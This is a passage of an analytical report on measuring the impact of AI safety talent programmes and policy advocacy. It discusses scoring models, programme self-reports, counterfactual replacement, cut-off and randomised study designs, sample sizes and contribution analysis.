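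The scores also depend on the discount rate. At 20%, a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year done today. A student about to enter the third year of university would need roughly those eight years to finish a PhD. But some researchers think the best safety work can't be done until there are more advanced AI systems to study. Someone who valued research 20% more for each year of delay would value a year of research done eight years from now more than four years done today. The university group, which included PhD students, ranks first of the four at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

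Readers objected most to the baselines, which the Center included to put the scores in context. The baselines are estimates of the value of simply paying someone to study trojans, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in an AI system. Employing a talented scientist for a year at $500,000 would produce an estimated 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. Supporting a PhD student for five years at $250,000 would produce 8.7, or 35 per $1 million.

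One reader could not see how a single year of work could equal 84. Others in the discussion traced the number to the assumptions that the scientist had ten times average ability and that trojans were ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying them gives 100, which the discount and a small productivity adjustment reduce to 84. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. A third asked how the Center had estimated differences in ability and which inputs came from evidence the programmes had gathered.

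These weights determine whether training looks better than paying researchers directly. If the scientist had average ability, the score would fall from 170 to 17 per $1 million, below even the safety course's score. The ranking of the four student programmes is more believable than their position relative to direct funding, because the students' average abilities differ little in the model.

A funder also can't use the model to compare training with policy work. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the model implicitly assigns no value to work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a successful campaign for a safety law would score zero. The model can count activities that change what existing researchers study, and its estimate for one conference social event was 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

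### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that do a research project under a more experienced lead. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to find out what the camp had achieved. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, disclosed that Arb's two directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

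The assessment looked for people who had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. Only 24 past participants, about 10%, answered a survey. Four thought the camp had been pivotal in their starting this research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Holton and Yagudin relied more on a second method.

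They looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which had all taken place online and long enough ago for participants to have published since. Of these people, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting papers from the camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, later of Redwood Research, was considered representative. Holton estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

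The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Each new researcher would therefore cost between $6,000 (the smaller budget at a 10% rate) and $60,000 (the larger budget at a 5% rate). Holton and Yagudin treated $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. They also calculated a much lower rate of 1.6% by assuming that the camp had not changed the career of anyone who didn't answer the survey. At that rate, a new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

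Tracking careers was a clear improvement on asking participants, because it covered people who would not have answered. But the eight may have entered the field without the camp, since it attracts people who are already interested. The rate also comes from the fourth camp, which had 32 participants besides the research leads, while the cost comes from the ninth, which had 130. The calculation therefore assumes that participants in the much larger camp change careers at the same rate. A single publication was enough to count as success, and someone who became a useful engineer without publishing was not counted.

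Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid people about $53,000 a year to learn AI safety research. The camp looked cheaper, even if every grant had produced a researcher. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that matches newer researchers with mentors, replied that programmes for different career stages depend on each other. MATS mostly tries to speed up people who might enter the field anyway, and several of its fellows had already attended the camp.

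In the discussion that followed, Holton converted the camp's cost into the Center for AI Safety's unit. At $30,000 per researcher, and assuming each goes on to produce ten QARYs, $1 million buys about 333 QARYs. Holton thought this was similar to the result for the Center's safety course, but the course had scored 19, while the stipends had scored a much closer 340.

Another reader, Joel Becker, objected that ten QARYs was far too many. At a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career adds up to only about five years of present research, and the Center counted an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then replaced the ten years with 4.5, assumed that only half of the new researchers became scientists, and ignored the rest, which reduced the result to about 75. If the new researchers took three years to enter the field, it would halve to about 38. With all these corrections, the full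 range of costs, from $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, gives results from 190 down to 19. None of these figures adjusts for the researchers' ability or the relevance of their topics, so the camp's score can't be ranked against those of the Center's programmes.

### Programmes' own reports

In 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reviewed 17 programmes and found none besides the camp that had commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details.

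Three large programmes illustrate the differences. BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants, offers online courses of 25 to 40 hours. ARENA teaches machine learning skills for AI safety in a five-week course in London. MATS selected about 120 fellows from about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. All the results in the table come from the programmes themselves. The earlier MATS survey appears in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024).

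| Report | People covered | Response rate | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, November 2026 | Not given | Not given | An "impactful" role within six months, not defined | 25% |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 29 participants | 100% | In a hiring process for an AI safety job at the end of the course | 4 people |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 who finished | 100% | A confirmed full-time AI safety job starting within four months | 6 people |
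| utilistrutil, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes | 46% | Describing one's own work as AI alignment or control | 78% |
| MATS, third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni, 106 of them in the results by cohort | Not given | Working at an AI safety organisation | 83–100%, depending on cohort |

BlueDot's 25% is hard to interpret. If it applied to all of the more than 10,000 alumni BlueDot counts, more than 2,500 people would have found such roles, over twice the 1,100 in the 2025 headcount of the whole field. That headcount missed many people, and BlueDot may include biosecurity jobs or count only recent graduates. Some graduates may also have held suitable jobs before the course. An earlier BlueDot study was much clearer. It found that 123 graduates of the 2022 alignment course, or 37% of the cohort, were working roughly full-time on AI safety.

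ARENA gives far more detail, including facts that weaken its own case. All six people with confirmed jobs in the summer of 2026 had received their offers before the course began. ARENA directly linked two other hiring processes to participants' time there, and one more in the winter cohort, which makes three clear leads among 55 people. However, the final survey was too early to measure careers, because it took place on the last day, when most of the others were still applying for jobs or planning to.

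The rest of ARENA's evidence is mostly participants' self-ratings. Their confidence in building one kind of learning agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10 in the summer and from 5.5 to 9.0 in the winter. The summer cohort gained more but finished less confident, so a funder who compared only the gains could prefer the weaker cohort. Summer participants also estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. If that is right, the five-week course saved 26 people about 4.6 weeks each, or about 2.4 years of work in total. This may be too low for some, since one participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

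If 78% of the 46% of alumni who replied to MATS's 2024 survey were working on alignment, they made up 36% of all alumni of those programmes. If everyone who didn't reply was also working on alignment, the share would be 90%. The true share lies between these figures and is probably well above 36%, because people with relevant jobs can be too busy to fill in a survey.

No such check is possible for the 2025 survey. MATS acknowledged that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact. The results also contain contradictions. The accompanying text says 50–80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, which is lower than most of the figures by cohort. It also says alumni mentioned connections and a stronger CV most often as benefits, but research and technical skill ranks first in the count, with 32 mentions. In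 the newest cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap. A funder should put little weight on these numbers until MATS explains them.

Totals from different programmes can't be added together either, because more than one programme could count the same person as a success. An analyst who reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships found that 21.5% had attended more than one. One former AI Safety Camp participant described taking a separate introductory course at the same time, then completing two rounds of MATS before receiving a grant for independent research.

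### What the scores leave out

Counting researchers or QARYs does not measure whether their research lowers the risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety's relevance weights come closest, but they reflect the Center's opinion of research topics and would not change if a whole line of work failed. Holton and Yagudin assumed that more AI safety research is good, and did not judge the quality of the papers because they considered it too difficult. Citations or the opinions of independent experts would give some indication of quality, but neither would show that anyone used the research to make an AI system safer.

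Training can also work against safety, because the skills needed to study an AI system are useful for building a more powerful one, and some graduates of safety programmes take jobs doing that. In its 2024 report, MATS listed three alumni who described themselves as working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one also did alignment work. The analyst who studied the nine fellowships made a quick estimate, without a formal definition, that about 4.5% of alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

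These numbers are small, but one person who speeds up a leading company's work could offset several who make modest contributions to safety. In its examples, the Center gives research outside safety a relevance of zero, so a graduate who goes on to make AI more powerful counts the same as one who leaves research. A funder who thinks such work increases the risk would have to give it a negative weight, and a programme's total could then fall below zero. The harm is hard to estimate, partly because the company might otherwise have hired someone equally able and because a safety-minded employee may do some good there.

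The value of a research year is also changing as AI systems do more of the research. A QARY is 2,000 hours of a person's time, and someone with capable AI assistants can do much more in that time than in 2023. This doesn't necessarily make every additional person more valuable. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that automation was raising the standard people had to meet to contribute. If so, a year of work by an experienced research lead may be worth more than before, while a year by a recent graduate may be worth less. The interviews didn't measure the size of either effect, and none of the programmes adjust for them in their reports.

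Automation would lower the scores of programmes for younger students most. Suppose AI systems took over safety research entirely eight years after a programme ended. At the Center's discount rate, a student who started research two years after the programme would have done about 74% of the discounted work expected over a full career. A student who spent those eight years finishing a degree and a PhD would have done some doctoral research, which the model counts at a tenth of a scientist's research, and would never reach the years that make up most of the score.

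## What would have happened without the programme?

When MATS invited applications for its ninth programme, it said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This figure includes anyone who would have been doing so without MATS. The programme scores in the previous section all depend on subtracting such people, and most rely on guesses to do it.

### Entry, jobs and money

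The imaginary group's course changed eight careers, not counting graduates who would have found research jobs anyway. Suppose that in four of those cases the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. The course then added only four researchers to the field, because it merely changed who held the other four posts.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, reviewed 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. She argued that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role. She found no programme that had published anything on the second condition. The closest was 80,000 Hours, which reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

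Replacement can also be partial. If the runner-up for a job would have been 80% as productive as the graduate, hiring the graduate adds a fifth of the graduate's output. The runner-up may then take another safety job that would have gone to a third person, who then takes one from a fourth. If the number of posts is fixed, the field gains the difference in productivity between the graduate and the person who ends up without one.

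Money can be replaced as well. Suppose a funder pays $3 million for the course, but a second funder would have paid if the first had refused. The course would have run either way, so the first funder's grant freed $3 million of the second funder's money. If the second funder spends it on a project that adds two researchers, the first funder's grant added two researchers, although the first funder will record four. If the second funder leaves the money in the bank because it lacks the staff to evaluate proposals, the grant achieved nothing in the short run.

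### Bringing a result forward

Some programmes mainly aim to help people do sooner what they would have done later, as Ryan Kidd said of MATS.

A speed-up has value if research done now is worth more than the same research done later. If research loses a fraction d of its value with each year of delay, bringing a result forward by s years gains this share of the result's present value:

gain = 1 − (1 − d)^s

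At the 20% annual discount rate that the Center for AI Safety used, doing a piece of work one year earlier gains 20% of its value, six months earlier gains about 11%, and one month earlier gains about 2%. The same formula applies to a long career, so helping someone start one year earlier counts for a fifth as much as creating a career that would not otherwise have happened.

A 20% annual discount is like assuming a one-in-five chance each year that the research will arrive too late to matter. With a 5% discount, the same one-year speed-up would gain only a twentieth of the career's value. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years therefore have good reason to value such speed-ups more than others do.

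An earlier MATS survey, which Kidd quoted in a reply to Thomas-Walters, provides numbers for the formula. In it, 10% of alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. If 100 alumni each published one equally valuable paper, and the 10% gained exactly six months, then at a 20% discount all the speed-ups are worth between 1.3 and 2.5 papers. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If even five of the 100 papers depended on the programme, those five would be worth more than all the speed-ups combined. Earlier entry into a job could be worth more than earlier publication, but the figures Kidd quoted don't cover it.

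Kidd also cited two founders. Marius Hobbhahn said Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. If both are right, MATS can claim a share of everything Apollo does, but only a share of what Timaeus gained by starting earlier.

Helping a fellow start a job a year early can still displace someone else. If another capable person would have held the post for that year, the field has gained little.

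### What a surplus of applicants shows

In 2026 a university student choosing a career published a calculation estimating that one more AI safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to the global health charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends. The student assumed a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the researcher's place, and described that figure as a judgement call. At 10%, the result would fall to $1.7 million.

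The student's only evidence for the factor was that applications to MATS were growing 1.8 times a year and the number of "deployed" researchers only 1.25 times, which the student took to mean that replacement was less than certain. But at those rates, applications would rise almost sixfold in three years while deployed researchers roughly doubled, tripling the number of applications per researcher. Other things being equal, that makes each researcher easier to replace.

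The student's reading could still be right if most applicants fell short of the standard, because capable people would then be scarce despite the large number of applicants. But the number of researchers could also be growing slowly because there are too few organisations to employ them or programmes to train them. *AI safety undervalues founders*, the 2025 post from which the figures come, interprets them this way. The post, written by someone who helped to build MATS, argues that the field needs more founders and does not discuss whether researchers are replaceable. If the post is right, one more researcher mostly competes for existing places, while a founder creates new ones.

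The figures themselves are also weak. The post doesn't explain how its author counted deployed researchers, and it opens with a warning that many of its claims lack substantiation. An earlier version of *AI safety undervalues founders* put the growth in mentor applications at 1.5 times a year, while the later version puts it at 2.2. The earlier version gave no figure for fellows' applications, saying only that they were growing even faster. Application totals also count some people more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before.

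A better sign of competition is the number of people finishing these programmes. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. Some attend more than one programme, but the whole field had only about 600 technical staff in 2025, according to the public headcount. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers, so a graduate who takes a junior research post is probably easier to replace than one who can fill any of those roles.

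Even with 18 applicants for every place, the second-best may not be as good as the best. However, selectors do seem to find it hard to tell good applicants apart. In an unsigned analysis of its own selection, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The figure is low partly because only admitted fellows were rated, and they were already similar. Thomas-Walters also describes a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who eventually did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

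If selectors can't predict who will do well, applicants just below the admission cutoff are probably about as good, on average, as those just above it. That doesn't make everyone replaceable, because a few fellows may turn out to be far more productive than the rest, and a different choice of applicants might have missed them.

Employers could answer much of this question. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, at each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Posts that stay empty for months or are advertised repeatedly would indicate a real shortage of candidates.

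### Asking participants

Every programme in Thomas-Walters's review that mentioned a counterfactual estimated it by asking participants. This costs little, and participants know things about their own plans that outsiders don't. But they can't observe what would have happened if they had been rejected, and grateful alumni, who are the most likely to reply, may give the programme too much credit.

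The wording also affects the estimate, because MATS combined "possibly" and "probably" in its 78%. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the paper depended on MATS and "probably" means 70%. Out of every 100 people, 78 gave one of these answers. If 70 of them answered "possibly" and 8 answered "probably", about 20 papers depended on the programme. If 70 answered "probably" and 8 answered "possibly", about 51 did.

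In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters saw this as a sign that MATS selects people who would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but these alumni might also have been willing to work unpaid because the mentoring was valuable and not available elsewhere.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), which helps people find work at animal charities, tried to use interviews to correct its count of placements for what would have happened anyway. Its unit is the impact of making a top candidate "materialize out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective animal charity. It credited its online course with five of these units so far. The correction makes the count more accurate, but the count still depends on what participants believe would have happened without the programme.

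### Applicants just below the cut-off

A programme can instead compare the people it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If admission requires a score of 70, applicants with 69 and 71 should be almost equally able, so a large difference in their later careers probably comes from the programme. In the full version of this method, called a regression discontinuity design, the analyst plots career outcomes against scores and measures the jump at the cut-off.

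None of the 17 programmes had published such a comparison, although all of them reject most applicants and, according to Thomas-Walters, keep the applicants' scores and contact details. She proposed checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Researchers could look this up on LinkedIn, though they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, responded by publishing its impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

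An older attempt to answer this question comes from outside AI safety. The organisers of an early camp on rational thinking admitted the 25 people they most wanted. Their comparison group was the applicants who had passed the first screening but not the last. They acknowledged that the groups differed, and noted which rejected applicants had come closest to getting in.

Comparing the people admitted with applicants who narrowly missed out usually makes a programme look better than it is, because those applicants tend to be slightly weaker. But a rejected applicant may attend a similar programme or get in on a second attempt, which narrows the gap between the two groups. A programme that ran the comparison itself could also publish the result only if it was flattering. One commenter therefore recommended that the programme publicly announce in advance which outcomes it would measure and how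 it would analyse them, and have someone judge the applicants' careers without knowing who had been admitted.

The method also needs a cut-off that determines who gets in. MATS scored applicants to its main research track in summer 2026 and sent the top 600 or so to a final stage, where mentors ranked them. Comparing applicants just above and just below that cut-off would reveal little, because mentors almost never chose anyone near the bottom of the 600, so neither group was likely to attend. A useful comparison would have to be between the lowest-ranked people who received one of about 120 offers and those on the 63-person waiting list who never got a place.

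Some commenters objected that the design would miss the people who have the most impact. One with experience at ML4Good expected the top three in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and applicants like them are rarely near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither claim has been tested. But a funder deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60 mostly needs to know its effect on applicants near the cut-off, who would get the extra places. The design is therefore more useful for deciding whether a programme should grow than whether it should exist.

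### Randomised offers

Drawing lots removes most of the remaining doubt about whether the groups were alike. A programme with 120 places could admit its best 80 applicants as usual, then draw lots among the next 80 for the other 40 places, so that only chance would decide who in that second group got in.

In 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills, compared 15 people it admitted with a control group of 17. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) reports that participants did become more emotionally stable and more confident that they could solve problems. But the organisers had expected some positive results by chance, because they were asking so many questions of so few people. The Center dropped the control group from its next study because it would have had to find people who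 wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two much larger trials. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible. In the first, 161 of 321 applicants were invited to a nine-week online course, and the rest formed the control group. In the second, 68 of 134 applicants were invited to a one-hour careers call. Six months after applying, participants answered questions about their attitudes, career plans and related behaviour.

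Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs that both services helped, though not by changing attitudes. But more people in the control groups did not complete the second survey, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. Only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course finished it, and the analysis rightly included everyone invited who provided usable data. It therefore measured the effect of being offered a course, which is smaller than the effect of completing one if those who drop out gain little.

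The team also checked LinkedIn to see which jobs people held 7.5 to 13 months after applying. This check didn't depend on survey responses, and the team considered the results promising. However, the team judged the careers subjectively, and few people could have changed jobs in that time.

Kidd gave several reasons for not randomising admission to MATS. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want only the strongest applicants. He believes that AI may soon match human abilities, which would make a weaker cohort a significant loss. The results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections apply most strongly to a lottery for all places. They apply less to a lottery among applicants whom mentors already find hard to rank, and not at all to a study of past applicants who narrowly missed admission, since that would not affect any cohort.

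A randomised trial can still be misleading about the size of the field. Suppose 320 people compete for a fixed 120 jobs, and half of them win places on a course. The course makes them better candidates, so they take 72 of the jobs and the control group takes 48. In the trial, the course appears to raise the employment rate from 30% to 45%. But employers would have filled all 120 jobs anyway, and the graduates' extra jobs came at the expense of the control group. Comparing applicants near a cut-off has the same problem, so a funder also needs evidence from employers.

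### How many people a study needs

Small cohorts make any of these comparisons difficult. Suppose 30% of similar people enter the field without a programme and 45% enter with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power of the study, of detecting one that does. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

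n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two entry rates. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 people in each group. The required number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller.

| Share entering the field with the programme, compared with 30% without it | People needed in each group |
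|---|---|
| 60% | about 40 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 45% | about 160 |
| 40% | about 350 |
| 35% | about 1,370 |

Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, another research fellowship. MATS has since grown to about 120. With 60 people in each group, a study would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%. It would probably find no significant difference, which a careless reader could take to mean that the programme had failed. The cut-off design normally needs even more people than a randomised trial, because only applicants near the cut-off are informative.

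One solution is to combine cohorts. ARENA would need about six cohorts of 30, and an equal number of comparable rejected applicants, to reach 160 in each group. If MATS allocated 40 places in each cohort by lottery, it would reach the same number after four cohorts.

Several programmes could also combine their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends. Analysts would compare accepted and rejected applicants within each cohort and then average the differences, to avoid comparing a selective programme's fellows with applicants another programme rejected. But the average could mislead readers about any one programme. A combined gain of 15 percentage points might come from one programme that adds 25 and another that adds 5.

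Overlap between programmes makes their effects harder to measure. Suppose a quarter of the control group attended a similar programme elsewhere and benefited as much. The control group's rate would rise from 30% to almost 34%, and the study would need about 290 people in each group instead of 160. Pooling records would at least show who had gone elsewhere. Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, is building a shared database of participants and applicants that could help.

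### Research grants in a larger field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds far more researchers than AI safety has, and its reviewers score every application. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used all applications for standard research grants from 1980 to 2000 to compare applicants who narrowly won or missed funding. A grant was worth about $1.7 million. Winning one led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that a similar applicant without the grant published about 14 papers in that time.

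In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Lefgren also studied fellowships for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. A fellowship also led to about one more publication, but this was a 20% increase because these researchers published less to begin with. They are closer in career stage to the people on AI safety fellowships, though a publication in medicine is a poor guide to the value of a career in AI safety.

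*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that among applications scored in the top 20%, the exact score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in later productivity. This makes it more reasonable to treat applicants on either side of a funding line as similar.

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that a $1.7 million NIH grant led to only one extra paper partly because researchers who lost the grant found other money. Suppose, for illustration, that rejected applicants raised an average of $1.2 million elsewhere. The study would then have measured the effect of an extra $0.5 million. When the NIH funded someone, the $1.2 million that person would otherwise have received also became available to other scientists, whose papers the comparison left out. The 7% is therefore a fair estimate of what one grant did for one applicant, but it can't be used to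 estimate how much research would be lost if the NIH stopped making grants.

Winning an award can also attract later funding. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of applicants in the United Kingdom, found no significant effect of an award on publications or citations, but a large rise in winners' later research income. If later funders treated the award as a sign of quality, some of that income would probably otherwise have gone to other applicants. Places on selective AI safety fellowships may similarly signal quality to employers. If so, they save employers time identifying good candidates, which is a different benefit from adding researchers to the field.

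AI safety applicants may find it harder to replace a lost grant, since Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the known funding. Rejected fellowship applicants have more alternatives. If applicants MATS narrowly rejected did almost as well as its fellows, this might be because they had trained elsewhere. MATS would then have made little difference to applicants near its cut-off, and a funder would have reason not to pay for more places there. But the field could still lose many researchers if all the programmes closed at once, and comparing one programme's fellows with the applicants it narrowly rejected would not show how many.

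## How can anyone tell whether advocacy changed a policy?

A training programme can compare the people it admitted with similar people it turned away. The imaginary group that briefed a legislature on accident reporting has only one bill to study, and nobody can observe what the committee would have drafted without the briefing.

### Why cohort methods fail

Similar campaigns can end very differently. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars, had a workable plan ready well in advance, and won a major law in 2010. Supporters of a market in carbon emission permits campaigned for more than a decade with the backing of large businesses, but their bill never reached the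 Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck, in which case the results don't show that the first campaign was better.

If a funder paid for campaigns in only some American states, the other states would be a poor comparison group because the campaigns could affect them too. According to Teles and Schmitt, state welfare reforms of the 1980s and early 1990s changed the debate across the country and encouraged politicians to attempt larger national changes.

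An evaluation's result also depends on its timing. Opponents of the US military's ban on openly gay service spent years on persuasion and lawsuits before Congress repealed the ban in 2010. An evaluation two years into that work might have found no results. Measuring early can also make a campaign look more successful than it was. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous when it passed, but later changes undid much of it.

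Advocates, unlike teachers, usually have opponents who adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show public support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. A tactic may therefore achieve less next time than it did in the past.

Asking the officials involved may not reveal whether advocacy changed a policy. Some officials avoid crediting outsiders when they explain a decision, according to the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*. Advocates often have good reason to accept this, because a legislator may defend a clause harder if she can present it as her own idea. A very influential group may therefore leave little public evidence of its influence. Every group also has a reason to exaggerate its role when it reports to funders.

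### Judging advocates over many campaigns

Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible, and that funders should evaluate the advocates instead. They cared most about whether an organisation notices when political conditions change, understands its opponents and can switch tactics. They advised funders to support a wide range of groups and strategies, accept many failures, and judge their grants as a whole over the longest period they can.

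Grant officers would learn about a group by staying close to the politics, reading what the group writes, and finding out whom policymakers take seriously. They would also have to count the group's benefits to others. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, developed young advocates and regularly lost them to more prominent organisations. Teles and Schmitt saw this turnover as a success, because the wider movement gained skilled people.

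Looking at many campaigns reduces the effect of luck, but only slowly. Suppose an average group wins 20% of its campaigns and an excellent one wins 40%. Over ten campaigns, the average group has about a 12% chance of winning four or more, and the excellent group has about a 38% chance of winning three or fewer. If one group in ten is excellent, nearly two-thirds of the groups with at least four wins will be average groups that got lucky. In Firetail's interview *A shield not a sword*, Teles himself warned that people almost always read too much into political victories. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which the advocate must have a bullet ready but chance mostly decides when it fires.

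This approach leaves much to the funder's judgement, which may be poor. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, which presents a scoring method from the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He found that experts develop reliable intuition only if events are regular enough to predict and they have long practice learning the patterns. Chess players meet both conditions, but grant officers may not meet either if politics is as chaotic as Teles and Schmitt believe. For example, someone who has just won a campaign through publicity may overrate publicity in the next one.

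Teles and Schmitt could reply that a grant officer only has to recognise a capable organisation, which may be easier than predicting when a bill will pass. But they offer little evidence that funders can do this. They say conservative American foundations had great success by trusting their staff's judgement, but don't compare those foundations with funders who chose grantees in other ways. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a grant officer was judging well or favouring friends. And the approach takes a lot of grantmakers' time, which is already scarce in AI safety.

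Teles and Schmitt had named the Walton Family Foundation as a funder that already judged organisations in this way. Three of its staff disagreed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, arguing that funders can hold advocacy to measurable targets. Their main example was a grant for a report on teacher quality. The foundation expected press coverage and downloads, and also counted a public citation by the US education secretary as evidence of success. Anyone can verify these outcomes, but none of them is a change in policy. In the Firetail interview, Teles called report downloads a "vanity metric".

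Advocacy evaluators who responded to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is hard to evaluate, but pointed out that their field has tools besides randomised trials. Two of them, contribution analysis and process tracing, can work for a single case.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for programmes where an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator writes down how the programme should lead to its result, then checks whether events followed that path and whether other influences explain the result better. Mayne's 2008 ILAC brief, *Contribution Analysis*, divides the work into six steps.

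For the reporting clause, the evaluator first chooses a question that can be answered. When dozens of people work on a bill, asking to what extent the briefing caused the clause may be meaningless, but the evaluator can usually ask whether the briefing made a difference. The evaluator also checks at this stage whether the group could plausibly have contributed much. If it sent one junior employee to one short meeting, further evaluation may not be worth the expense.

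The evaluator then sets out the theory of change and the assumptions behind each link. Here, the theory is that committee staff attended the briefing, became worried about unreported accidents and asked for draft text, which the chair then accepted. The evaluator also lists other possible influences, such as a newspaper investigation or a similar law abroad.

The third step is to gather existing evidence, including successive drafts of the bill, hearing transcripts and press reports. The fourth is to assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak points. For example, the evidence may show when the clause appeared but not why the chair accepted it. The fifth step is to seek new evidence on that question, for instance by interviewing the chair's staff and people who lobbied against the clause. Finally, the evaluator revises the story and may repeat the last few steps.

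Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that the programme contributed if the evidence supports the main links and the evaluator has ruled out or allowed for other influences. Kane, Levine and colleagues adapted the procedure for American advocacy in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* and wrote rival explanations into the theory of change from the start. This is useful because the group usually supplies the first account of what happened, and an evaluator who looks only for evidence of that account will probably find some.

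Mayne distinguished results that a programme controls from those it can only influence. The group controls its briefing and can influence the committee directly, but has much less influence on whether companies prevent accidents. An evaluator can sometimes rely on existing research for the later links. In a vaccination programme, counting vaccinations may be enough, because earlier programmes have established that they produce immunity. AI policy has a much shorter record, so even good evidence that the group changed the clause does not show whether the clause makes anyone safer.

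Contribution analysis can give a credible account of how advocacy contributed to a policy change, but it doesn't quantify the effect. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) warns that the method isn't suitable for measuring return on investment or establishing attribution. Slides by Kane, Levine and colleagues (2018) note that it takes time and requires access to both advocates and policymakers. Funders can pay for the time, but legislators have no obligation to tell a charity's evaluator why a clause changed.

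### Process tracing

Contribution analysis has no fixed rule for weighing each piece of evidence. In process tracing, the evaluator asks how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false. Political scientists use these likelihoods to sort evidence into four kinds of test. In the example, the hypothesis is that the group's briefing led the committee to add the reporting clause, and the main rival is that the committee would have added it anyway.

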